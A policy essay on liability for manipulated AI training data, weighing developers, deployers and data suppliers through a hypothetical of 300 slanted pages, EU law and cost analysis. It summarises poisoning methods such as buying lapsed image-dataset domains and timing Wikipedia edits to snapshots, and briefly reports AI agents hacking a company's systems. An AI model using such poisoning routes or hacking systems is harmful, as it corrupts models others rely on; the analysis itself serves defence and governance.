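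AI models can still cite a publisher after it has been sanctioned. In *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, Nilsson-Julien reports a test by the British think tank Demos. Its researchers took 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human-rights group under EU and US sanctions, and asked models from five companies about them. All five models cited the group as a favourable source. In 16.6% of responses, the model treated the group's material as a legitimate part of the debate, repeated it uncritically or endorsed it. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked false claims in some way. OpenAI replied that the researchers had used a retired model that was never in the public ChatGPT. Mistral similarly distinguished the raw model they tested from its finished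 product. The percentages may therefore not apply to current chatbots, but the companies did not deny that the citations occurred.

Now suppose that one article contains a made-up account of soldiers burning a village. If it names an officer, that officer may be able to sue for defamation, but a false claim about an army in general is often not an offence. The falsehood does make the campaign easier to detect. Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* that developers compare training material with the work of fact-checking organisations. This check could catch the false account, but the other 299 articles would pass.

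### Three kinds of gap

In the original version of the case, nobody has a clear duty to look for accurate but one-sided pages, so their slant can reach the model even if everyone follows the law.

In other situations, the responsible party cannot see the problem. Suppose the ministry's contract makes the tool's vendor responsible for biased output. The vendor can read the ministry's confidential briefings but not the training data, and the developer, who has that data, cannot read the briefings. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes model providers, training-data sources, customers and outside systems as "mutually suspicious actors", any one of which can make the whole system misbehave. None of them has much reason to share its records with the others.

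Time makes this worse. According to the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice, information leading up to a serious incident is often dispersed, and may be lost or overwritten before a company learns of the incident. Signatories therefore accept the need to keep records beforehand. But even with complete records, a developer would not know which 300 addresses to look up.

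Someone who sees the problem may also have no duty to report or repair it. An engineer reviewing data for the developer's next model might come across the contractor's site and work out what it is for. The engineer could exclude the site from that data, leave the current model on sale and tell neither the ministry nor other developers that may have copied the same pages. The reporting rules above would require nothing more. In April 2026 the EU official Chiara Zannini said that AI developers should cooperate to identify grooming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Cooperate to detect 'LLM grooming,' EU official tells AI companies*), but they are free to ignore her appeal.

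Fixing one of these gaps can leave the others open. If a law made the ministry responsible for detecting slant, the ministry still could not inspect the training data. Access to the data would help it find the pages, but would not oblige the developer to retrain the model.

### Would enforcing existing law be enough?

One reasonable view is that lawmakers have already done their part. The EU AI Act names data poisoning in Article 15, and Congress has told the Defense Department to treat it as a supply-chain risk. The American computer-damage offence covers "information" as well as code. Siva Kumar and colleagues say the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has "surprisingly kept up" with three decades of technological change. On this view, courts and regulators should apply existing laws before anyone writes new ones, which might be clumsier and restrict lawful speech.

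The argument works well for the stolen password and fairly well for the bribed rater, but poorly for the 300 pages, because Article 15 does not cover the briefing tool. Suppose instead that the ministry uses the same model in a tool for assessing asylum claims, a use on the AI Act's high-risk list, and that the delayed rules are in force. The tool's provider would have to take appropriate measures against data poisoning, and the slant could harm an applicant from the border district.

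Even then, a regulator would have to decide whether the contractor had poisoned anything. Article 15 refers to unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Hershkovitz uses "data poisoning" to include placing manipulated content in open sources that developers later scrape, but Danet distinguishes flooding public sources from classical poisoning. The regulator could choose the broader meaning, but it would then be settling a new question about the law's scope, not just enforcing the law. And the duty would fall on the tool's provider, which has never seen the 300 pages.

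A different objection is that the law is right to leave the contractor alone. Generative engine optimisation, the practice of publishing material so that chatbots will pick it up, is a growing business whose ordinary customers are companies promoting their brands. Carl Miller of Demos told Nilsson-Julien that the research does not accuse these firms of information warfare, though he thinks hostile states could easily adopt their techniques. If the activity is lawful for a shoe company, banning it for a foreign state's contractor requires a workable test of who is paying and why, which the published material does not show.

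But leaving the publisher alone does not settle what the developer owes its customers. Ferentinos and colleagues treat manipulated training data as a problem of trust and governance that developers can manage by filtering their sources, giving more weight to authoritative ones and limiting repetition. They expect developers that do this well to gain a competitive advantage, but that is a good incentive only if buyers can tell a well-filtered model from a slanted one. The ministry could not tell when it bought its tool, and a rival model trained on the same archive might have had the same slant.

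## The case that the developer should answer

The ministry had little chance of spotting the slant before it bought its tool. The developer had a better chance, because it held all 300 pages before the model existed. The case for making the developer answer starts from that difference and has four premises:

1. The developer chooses the training data. It decided to use the archive, and it set the filter that kept the contractor's articles.
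2. Only the developer can inspect the training run. The most capable models are all closed, as Rescorla notes, so customers use them on the provider's infrastructure and never see the internals.
3. The developer can spread the cost of checks and compensation over everyone who uses the model.
4. The developer profits from the scale that makes checking hard. It trains on trillions of words because that makes a better product, so it should also bear the risk of taking in more than anyone can read.

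NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a US government report that drew on public comments, supports giving developers a large share of the responsibility but not all of it. It finds that developers have privileged knowledge and "may be best positioned to manage certain risks", but it also finds good reasons to hold deployers accountable.

### The cheapest cost avoider

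The economic version of the argument comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argued that accident law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to charge the cost of an accident to whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. It need not be the party most to blame, which in the 300-page case is the contractor, who is abroad and probably out of reach.

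Suppose, for example, that 2,000 organisations use the developer's model, that there is a 10% chance a campaign like the contractor's has slanted it, and that a slanted model costs each organisation $10,000 on average. The expected loss across all of them is 10% × 2,000 × $10,000, or $2 million.

| | One check by the developer | Separate checks by 2,000 deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $500,000 | $3,000 each, $6 million in total |
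| Campaigns caught | 60%, with access to the data | 30%, with access only to answers |
| Expected loss prevented | $1.2 million | $600,000 |
| Net result | $700,000 gain | $5.4 million loss |

No deployer would run its own check, because it would spend $3,000 to avoid an expected loss of $300. Without liability, the developer may not check either, since its customers would bear the $2 million loss. Liability gives the developer a reason to check, and if it passes on the full cost of the check, each deployer pays $250.

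The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the developer's check caught fewer than 25% of campaigns, it would cost more than it saved. Deployers could also share one tester. If that test cost $50,000 and still caught 30%, the net gain would be $550,000, not much less than the developer's. The argument depends on how much seeing the data helps the developer, and on whether deployers can organise a shared test.

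### Three legal forms

A legislature or court could put this responsibility on developers in several ways.

To win a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the loss. Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented, so on the figures above, a developer that skipped the $500,000 check would look careless. But a ministry would have trouble proving what happened during training, and courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss. There is also no settled definition of reasonable care, since even the detailed ETSI standard does not specify what a check for manipulation involves.

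Under strict product liability, the claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Some proposals for AI would not require even a defect. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares strict liability to the rule for tiger owners, who must usually pay for any injuries their animals cause, however careful they were. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that American tort law's existing rules on ultrahazardous activities suit advanced AI.

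A statutory duty of care sets out in advance what the developer must do, and a regulator can enforce it before anyone suffers a loss. The security and risk duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act are a partial example. This form suits slanted briefings better than the other two because it does not require an injured claimant, but it does not by itself compensate anyone.

Most of the recent support for stricter liability comes from a different problem, models that attack computers. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that US senators from both parties are pushing to make both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. A law written for such attacks might not help a ministry that received biased summaries.

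### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has gone furthest with strict liability, which is liability without fault. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, calls this the "sole means" of fairly sharing the risks of modern technological production. The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that companies first put on the EU market or into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, can bring them under the new ones.

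A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and many countries were late in passing them. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three member states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and seven that had taken first steps. The law firm knew of no public progress in the other five.

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, which settles an old uncertainty. AI providers count as manufacturers. If a vendor builds a defective model into its tool, an injured person can claim full compensation from either the vendor or the model's developer, and neither can exclude this liability by contract.

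A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so a developer could not avoid liability by blaming the contractor. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant records, and must presume the product was defective if the developer refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, was likely, and does not have to explain the model's inner workings.

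A developer still has a defence if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. What the developer itself knew is irrelevant. Member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. Reed Smith reports that Finland will keep its long-standing exclusion, while Germany retains the defence for most products. In a poisoning case, the defence would depend largely on whether any method known at the time could have found the problem.

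### Is a slanted briefing a defect?

The developer is probably not liable under the directive. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the preamble distinguishes this from fitness for use. A briefing tool that favours one side of a border dispute may be unfit for use, but it does not endanger the official who reads it. The preamble also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. The ministry could reply that its complaint is about the software that produced the briefing. The developer would answer that the harm came entirely from the briefing's content, and courts have yet to decide whether a model's answers count as information.

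Even if a court found a defect, the ministry could not claim, because only natural persons can. The directive covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes.

It leaves out purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination, unless another law covers them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that companies that sell AI agents under their own brand will be liable for harm to people, but not for money that an agent loses. The ministry lost a diplomatic position, which is even further from the listed harms.

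The result would be different if someone had poisoned a medical model and a patient had received the wrong dose. The patient would have a bodily injury, the product would be unsafe, and the attacker's involvement would not protect the manufacturer from liability. So the directive gives developers a reason to guard against poisoning that could injure someone, but very little reason to look for political slant.

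In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October 2026, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. The AI Act allows regulators to fine a developer, but it does not fill the gap in compensation.

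### How well the premises hold

Calabresi's principle only requires the developer to be better placed than anyone else, so it can apply even though no developer can read all its training data. According to OpenAI's public summary, the training text for GPT-6 Astra ran to more than ten trillion tokens, which would take one person more than 50,000 years of non-stop reading. But some useful checks involve little reading. In the 300-page case, running the same test briefings on the old and new models before release would have exposed the change, if the developer had thought to include a briefing on that border. It could then have searched its data for material on the dispute. Data filters also have limits, and a developer that ran sensible checks and still missed the campaign would have a good answer to a negligence claim.

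The argument that developers can spread the cost is strongest for large developers. A check that costs $500,000 comes to $250 per customer for a developer with 2,000 customers, but $10,000 per customer for one with 50. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, notes that training large models already brings high returns to scale, which tends to leave a market with few companies. Strict liability would add another large cost that is harder for small developers to bear. Kahn also warns that it could curtail open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' markets. The directive makes one concession to small software suppliers. A larger company that builds their software into its product may agree by contract not to recover compensation from them, though injured people can still sue them. A statutory duty could go further and vary with a developer's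 size, but checks on smaller models would then be weaker.

The case is harder to make against developers that release their weights, because they cannot recall downloaded copies or see who has altered them, and if the download was free, they cannot spread the cost through the price. The directive partly allows for this by excluding free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A commercial manufacturer that builds such software into its product is liable instead. The directive also generally excuses a manufacturer if the defect probably arose after release and outside its control, and someone who substantially modifies a product can become its manufacturer. But the contractor's slant was in the weights from the start. Developers that release weights do not normally release the training data, so only the developer could have found the 300 pages beforehand. Its loss of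 control over the copies is a better excuse for not repairing them than for not checking the model before release.

### Search results and model manipulation

The first premise is weakest when the influence arrives through retrieval, because the developer may never have chosen the page. OpenAI distinguished retrieval from model manipulation in October 2025, when it responded to *Talking points*, an audit by Maristany de las Casas (2025) for the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). The audit had found Russian state-attributed sources in 18% of chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine. OpenAI told the magazine WIRED that this was "not an issue of model manipulation". According to Firstpost's *Is Russia feeding ChatGPT, Gemini chatbots on Ukraine war?*, the company's point was that the audit concerned its search function, not the core model.

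The distinction is technically sound, since a chatbot can cite a propaganda site without anyone having changed its weights. Such citations may not involve a campaign. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* argues that they can reflect a shortage of credible pages on a topic. The ISD audit could not establish whether large-scale grooming was happening, because researchers had too little access to data.

But using this distinction to assign responsibility would excuse too much. If developers answered only for their weights, a contractor could publish pages for chatbots to find through search, and the developer would owe users nothing for the resulting answers. Yet OpenAI supplies both the model and the search function, and the user receives a single answer from the company. Maristany de las Casas recommends that chatbot companies block state-attributed sources or label them clearly, which they could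 do without retraining their models.

A German court has rejected a similar excuse. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked a publisher to subscription scams. In May 2026, the Munich court held Google directly liable because an overview is a new text, whereas a list of links only points to other people's, according to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026). Security Management reports that Google said it would appeal and that the overviews "are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web".

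The ruling is an interim injunction, and it supports only part of the case against developers. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, one ground for the ruling was that the overviews contained claims found in none of their sources. That ground would not apply to a chatbot that faithfully summarises the contractor's articles. Google was also both developer and deployer, so the court did not need to decide which role is liable.

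### The verdict on the 300 pages

On this view, the developer should answer for the slant in the ministry's briefings. The slant remained when the ministry turned off web search, so OpenAI's distinction would not help the developer. The developer chose the archive, was the only one who could have found the pages before training, and could have compared the new model with the old one for far less than its customers would have spent checking separately. It should have to explain what checks it ran, tell every affected deployer, and correct the model at its own expense.

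The developer should also compensate the ministry, but only if reasonable checks would have caught the campaign. Supporters of strict liability would make it pay either way, but they would need a new law, because the Product Liability Directive gives the ministry no claim. If the slant had come only from web pages that the briefing tool fetched, then by the same reasoning whoever chose the tool's search sources would be responsible, in this case the ministry or its vendor.

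## The case that the deployer should answer

The deployer, here the ministry or its vendor, chose the model as well as the search sources, wrote the system prompt and connected the tool to the ministry's files. The ministry then decided to use the tool on a border dispute. It employs people who work on the district every day, while the developer may never have expected a question about it.

This knowledge changes the cost comparison that favoured the developer. That comparison used an average loss of $10,000 per deployer. Suppose a slanted model would cost the ministry $500,000. With the same 10% chance of a slant, the expected loss is $50,000, and a $3,000 check that catches 30% of campaigns saves an expected $15,000. The ministry could probably catch more than 30%, because it knows which three or four disputes to ask about. A developer testing for 2,000 customers has no particular reason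 to choose the ministry's disputes.

Deployers are also easier to find. When a bank turns down a loan applicant, the applicant knows which bank to complain to but has probably never heard of the company that trained the model. If the bank has to answer, it can pursue its supplier.

### Why sector regulators begin with the user

Britain has left most AI regulation to existing sector regulators because the government thought they were best placed to understand the context, as Brown explained in 2023. A financial regulator can fine a bank or withdraw its licence, but it has much less power over a model developer in another country. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* adds the principled argument that the regulated firm controls the setting in which the AI acts on its behalf, even if it can't control everything the AI does.

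Starting with the deployer also prevents it from excusing itself by blaming the model. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to the same paper, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument and held that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for the result.

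Article 26 of the EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. Once it applies, deployers will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check the quality of input data they control, monitor the system, keep logs, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system poses a risk. The duty on input data could plausibly cover the web pages a tool retrieves, but it does not cover what the model learned in training.

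### How a deployer becomes a developer in law

Some deployers take on a supplier's duties as well. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

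The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still cooperate with the new provider and supply information and reasonable technical access, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A line in its terms of use could be enough to leave the new provider without this help.

In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said that a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the modified model's provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A company that passes this threshold has to document only its modification, unless the model is in the systemic-risk class, where further duties apply.

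Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The model has 70 billion weights, and its developer trained it on 7 trillion tokens. The bank fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens from old loan files. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token.

| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 70 billion × 7 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
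| Commission's threshold | One third of the original | 9.8 × 10²³ |
| Bank's fine-tuning | 6 × 70 billion × 50 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |

The bank's computing use is about 47,000 times below the threshold, so the bank does not become the model's provider. If it couldn't find out how much computing power the original model took, the guidelines would instead set a fixed threshold of a third of 10²³ operations for a model outside the systemic-risk class. The bank's use would still be about 1,600 times below that.

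The bank becomes the provider of the scoring system under the Act's ordinary definition because it built the system for a use on the high-risk list and put it into service under its own name. If it had instead bought a general office assistant and started scoring loans with it, the change of purpose would have made the bank the provider under Article 25.

From December 2027, the bank would therefore need appropriate measures against data poisoning in a model whose seven trillion training tokens it has never seen. Under Article 25, the bank should also have a written agreement with the model's supplier about information and technical access. This applies even to open general-purpose models, but the bank only downloaded this one. If the Act's open-source exemption applies, the developer has no duty to inform the bank.

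### The accountability horizon

The bank's position illustrates the main objection to starting with deployers. Scholars of AI supply chains call the limit of what a firm can see its "accountability horizon". A firm generally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies they deal with, but little beyond that. Developers have the same problem, since they rarely know what their customers' customers are doing with the model.

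Even within a single product, some instructions can be hidden from the deployer. *Position is Power* (2025), a paper on bias in system prompts, points out that each organisation in a chain can add its own prompt but sees only what it added. If the vendor of the briefing tool had added an instruction about how to describe territorial claims, the ministry might never find out.

In the case of the 300 pages, the user does not know about the upstream risk because the supplier has not noticed it either. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, which Microsoft funded, concludes that users end up with "regulatory liability for risks they cannot understand or control" and that rules aimed only at them are unlikely to work. It also describes a perverse incentive for firms to monitor their AI lightly, because they can then plausibly claim ignorance, whereas close monitoring produces evidence that they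 knew.

Deployers have limited power to demand more. In the supply-chain map by Cen and colleagues, the best-connected 10% of companies have about 80% of the recorded ties between companies, and about 85% of those that concern AI models. Government bodies and many business customers are far downstream, with US federal agencies and the US military near the end. The map counts ties rather than sales, so the percentages do not measure market power directly. But they suggest that a single ministry has little bargaining power, and that a buyer who changes vendors may get the same model under another name.

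The objection is weaker than it looks for a steady slant, because the ministry can read its own briefings without seeing the training data. If the briefings keep favouring one side, someone who knows the dispute can notice, although the horizon would stop the ministry from working out where the slant came from. The horizon is a much better excuse for missing a backdoor.

### Open-weight models

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has more control than most deployers. It can change the weights, keep an old version for comparison and use the model for as long as it likes, but it may have no supplier that it can hold to any commitments.

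This situation is common among American companies. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published an investigation into such companies' use of Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes the three companies they examined. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both said they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, so they have no contract that could include a warranty or a duty to report problems.

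Anysphere's customers were further removed from the original model's maker. The company built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from China's Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only when an independent developer worked it out. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) writes in the report's foreword that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products".

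None of this is evidence of tampering. The foreword compares Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment and warns that a company adopting a model takes on the priorities and assumptions of whoever trained it, which is a concern about origin. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which announces the findings, lists the investigation's subjects as the models' origin, data and training, how companies acquire them, and possible unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The finding closest to tampering is a warning that Chinese models' "behavior and security properties can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", but it does not report a case of tampering. Such differences could come from a backdoor, but also from ordinary choices about training data or from Chinese content rules.

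The chairs made 12 recommendations. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they include:

- an American initiative to build open-weight models;
- a standard for where companies get their models;
- an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product;
- a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions;
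- systematic evaluation of Chinese models.

The bill of materials would help deployers most, because Cursor's customers would have known about Moonshot's model from the start. It would not have helped the ministry unless it also covered training data in great detail. A ban on Chinese models would not have helped if the developer was American, since an American company can train on the same archive and pick up the same 300 pages. Systematic evaluation addresses the right problem, but there is no reason to limit it to models from one country.

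The investigation also exposes a weakness in the Commission's test for modified models. The Homeland Security Committee says a few thousand dollars of computing power is enough to strip the safeguards from a leading model by the Chinese company Zhipu. That would be a tiny fraction of the cost of training the model, so someone could drastically change its behaviour without coming near the one-third threshold.

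### What a deployer needs

It is reasonable to hold deployers accountable only if they have practical ways to protect themselves. The first is to test a model before buying it. ETSI's voluntary standard already calls for deployers (which it terms "system operators") to test before use, but the ministry would have to write its own questions. It could run ten briefings on each of its main disputes through the new model, the old one and a competitor's, and have its own specialists read the results. This would take a few days, but it might miss a slant that all three models share.

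Contract warranties can cover some of what the ministry cannot see. The developer could promise that it checked its data for organised campaigns, describe how it did so, and agree to correct or replace a slanted model at its own expense. The developer's own suppliers could make similar promises about their data. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* predicts that suppliers will resist promises about unpredictable behaviour, but gives an example of how regulators can overcome such resistance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource important work to ensure that their suppliers disclose developments that could seriously affect the service, cooperate with the regulator, and give the firm and its auditors access to data and premises. IT suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial firms. No regulator has set such requirements for the ministry's suppliers,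 so the ministry would have to negotiate alone or with other departments.

The ministry also needs a right to be told about problems the developer finds. An ordinary security clause would cover a break-in, but not an engineer who recognises the contractor's site and leaves it out of the next model's training data without telling customers. A better clause would require the developer to tell customers whenever it excludes material from later training because it suspects manipulation, and to name the subjects affected. Brown notes that a deployer that spots a problem must also be able to report it to the supplier able to fix it.

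Retrieval sources are easier to control. The ministry or its vendor can limit the tool to a list of approved sources, record the pages used in each briefing, and show officials which side published each one. The list needs review, because a carelessly chosen one could be as one-sided as the contractor's website.

Finally, a deployer has to be able to change models. DoorDash told the House committees that it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately but would need about six months to replace one embedded in a larger system. A deployer in that position might detect a slant and still have to keep using the model for half a year. Deployers can shorten that time by keeping the model separate from the rest of the product and testing a replacement in advance.

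### What the ministry has to answer for

On this view, the ministry should answer first. It used the tool on a dispute it understood far better than the developer did, and ten test briefings would probably have revealed the change. It should have to explain to parliament why it relied on briefings that no specialist had checked against other sources when it dropped its objection to the border posts. It should also stop using the tool for that dispute until someone has fixed the slant, and bear its own losses unless its contract passes them to the vendor or developer. If the contract has no such terms, the ministry should have to explain why.

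The ministry should not have to answer for the 300 pages being in the training data, which it could neither inspect nor change.

Even a ministry that caught the slant and switched to another model would protect only itself. The developer's other 1,999 customers would still have the slanted model, and the ministry would have no duty to warn them.

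## The case that data suppliers and hosts should answer

The contractor's 300 pages may also have reached the developer's competitors, because the archive offers its files to everyone. If the archive had left the pages out, no developer that relied on its copy would have trained a model on them. This is why stopping contamination at the data supplier is attractive.

Many AI models can depend on one data supplier. Common Crawl cites a finding that developers used filtered versions of its archive to train at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023. More than 80% of the training tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 came from the archive. Sheh and Geappen make a comparison with food recalls. A food manufacturer records the batch number of each ingredient, so if one is contaminated, the supplier can warn the batch's other buyers.

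Suppose ten developers train on the archive, and each has an expected loss of $2 million from a slanted model. If each spends $500,000 on a check that catches 60% of campaigns, they spend $5 million in total to prevent $12 million in losses, a net gain of $7 million. A single $500,000 check at the archive would produce a larger net gain if it caught more than 37.5% of campaigns. But the archive has no model to test, and its check would miss data that developers such as OpenAI collect with their own crawlers.

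Suppliers also differ too much for one rule to suit them all. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, Sherman (2025) warns that a single approach to all data would focus too heavily on one kind, and recommends matching each kind to existing security practices.

### What each supplier controls

Common Crawl is a non-profit with about 18 staff. Roughly once a month it publishes a new crawl, typically of more than two billion pages, which anyone can download for free. It decides which pages to visit first partly by how close a site is to the centre of the web's network of links, which measures how prominent the site is but not whether its content is honest.

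Its promises are mostly to site owners. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025), the archive's executive director, writes that its crawler obeys robots.txt, the file where site owners list what crawlers should leave alone, and that the archive complies with good-faith removal requests. But it can't edit published files without breaking their integrity, so it leaves pages covered by a request out of later crawls and hides them in its search tools. So if a journalist exposed the contractor, the 300 pages would remain in the old files, and developers could still download them.

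The Mozilla Foundation (2024) describes the archive's lack of curation as deliberate and argues that the archive and AI builders share responsibility. Developers generally train on filtered versions, and the filters behind popular ones are simplistic, often removing little more than pornography and menu text. Each version has its own maker, such as Google for C4 and Hugging Face for FineWeb. These makers already judge which pages are good enough, so checking for organised campaigns would extend their existing work, while it would be a much bigger change for the archive.

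Common Crawl charges nothing for its data, and its terms of use require users to cover its losses and legal costs. Who funds the archive is disputed. Common Crawl names the Elbaz Family Foundation as its main funder, and Skrenta says donations from AI companies meet a small fraction of its operating needs. The News/Media Alliance, an American publishers' group, disagrees. It calculated from the archive's tax filings that over 60% of the money donated in 2024 came from leading AI companies, data brokers or donors close to them, PPC Land reports. Both claims may be right, since one measures a share of operating needs and the other a share of donations. The more AI companies contribute, the easier it is to argue that they should also pay for screening.

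Volunteers write and correct Wikipedia's articles. The non-profit Wikimedia Foundation runs the site and regularly publishes copies for bulk download. The volunteers follow rules on neutrality and sourcing for readers' benefit, and have promised AI developers nothing. The foundation also sells large companies a faster feed of the articles, and it could make promises to those customers about the service without asking more of the volunteers.

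A host such as Hugging Face controls the accounts and file names on its platform, so it can check who is publishing under a well-known company's name and warn users about a bad file. But it can't inspect everything. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, concludes that no single organisation can fully vet the public datasets and outside models that AI development relies on.

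Developers have more leverage over suppliers they pay. According to the Reuters Institute, publishers have mostly either signed licences with AI companies or sued them, and a publisher negotiating alone is at a disadvantage against a much richer buyer. A developer could therefore insist on promises about who wrote the articles and who paid for them. Rating contractors are also paid, and they control who does the rating and who sees which answers. Surge AI was best placed to prevent the lapse that exposed its list of websites.

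### Data that changes after someone has checked it

Even if a supplier checks its data carefully, developers may receive something different. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the pictures would be expensive or raise privacy and copyright problems. Each user downloads the pictures from those addresses, so anyone who buys a lapsed domain on the list can replace the pictures that later users receive.

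Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that this was a real weakness. They bought lapsed domains that appeared in ten image datasets and recorded requests without supplying any pictures. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. In a separate test on their own copy of a dataset of about 400 million images, replacing 1,000 pictures made a model misidentify a chosen image 60% of the time. They checked two of the datasets for signs that anyone had used the method and found none.

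Wikipedia's weakness was instead that Wikimedia copied it on a predictable schedule. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when the software copies an article stays in the published copy even after editors correct the page. Carlini and colleagues estimated, without making any edits, that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles. The median for other languages was 8.2%. They expected limits on rapid editing and bans on offenders to keep the real figures lower.

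Dataset maintainers have fixed part of the first problem. Six of the datasets now come with a checksum for each image, and the most popular download tool can check images against them if the user turns on that option. But three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no checksums. Strict checking also discards a lot of harmless data, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million exactly matched the originals.

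Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the snapshot problem before Carlini and colleagues published their paper. The paper suggested holding each snapshot back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release, which would catch about 90% of vandalism instead of 50%. In May 2025, the NSA and its partners still described the snapshots as being taken at known times.

Neither fix would have stopped the contractor, whose pages never changed.

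### Records, signatures and warranties

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published a voluntary template for an AI bill of materials that covers datasets as well as models. It has ten items for each dataset, including its origin, how it was collected and processed, its licence and a checksum.

A developer could complete that list truthfully by naming the archive and writing "web crawling", which would not lead anyone to the contractor. Suppose instead that the developer keeps a similar record for every page. The entry for one of the contractor's articles might look like this:

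| Item | Entry | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | "Treaty Rights in the Border District", with its web address | Finds the page in the training data |
| Creator | Border Heritage Review Ltd, owner of the site | Links it to the other 299 articles |
| Collection | Archive's web crawl, 14 March | Identifies the crawl that other developers may have used |
| Checksum | Matches the archive's copy | Shows that the text did not change after collection |
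| Processing | No duplicate found; passed the quality filter | Shows which checks the page passed |
| Licence | None stated | Shows that the developer had no contract with the site |
| Used in | Pre-training of the current model | Identifies the customers to warn |

Once someone suspects the site, the developer can use the record to find all 300 articles quickly and tell its customers which models it trained on them. Even before then, an analyst might notice that one company had published 300 articles about a single district in six months.

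But a local history society might do the same. The record doesn't show who paid for the articles, why, or what the writers left out. Adding a line for the funder would help only if the contractor filled it in honestly. The contractor could also attach a valid digital signature to every page, because a signature confirms only who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since. The NSA and its partners similarly say of signed media that the attached information cannot by itself establish whether the content is true.

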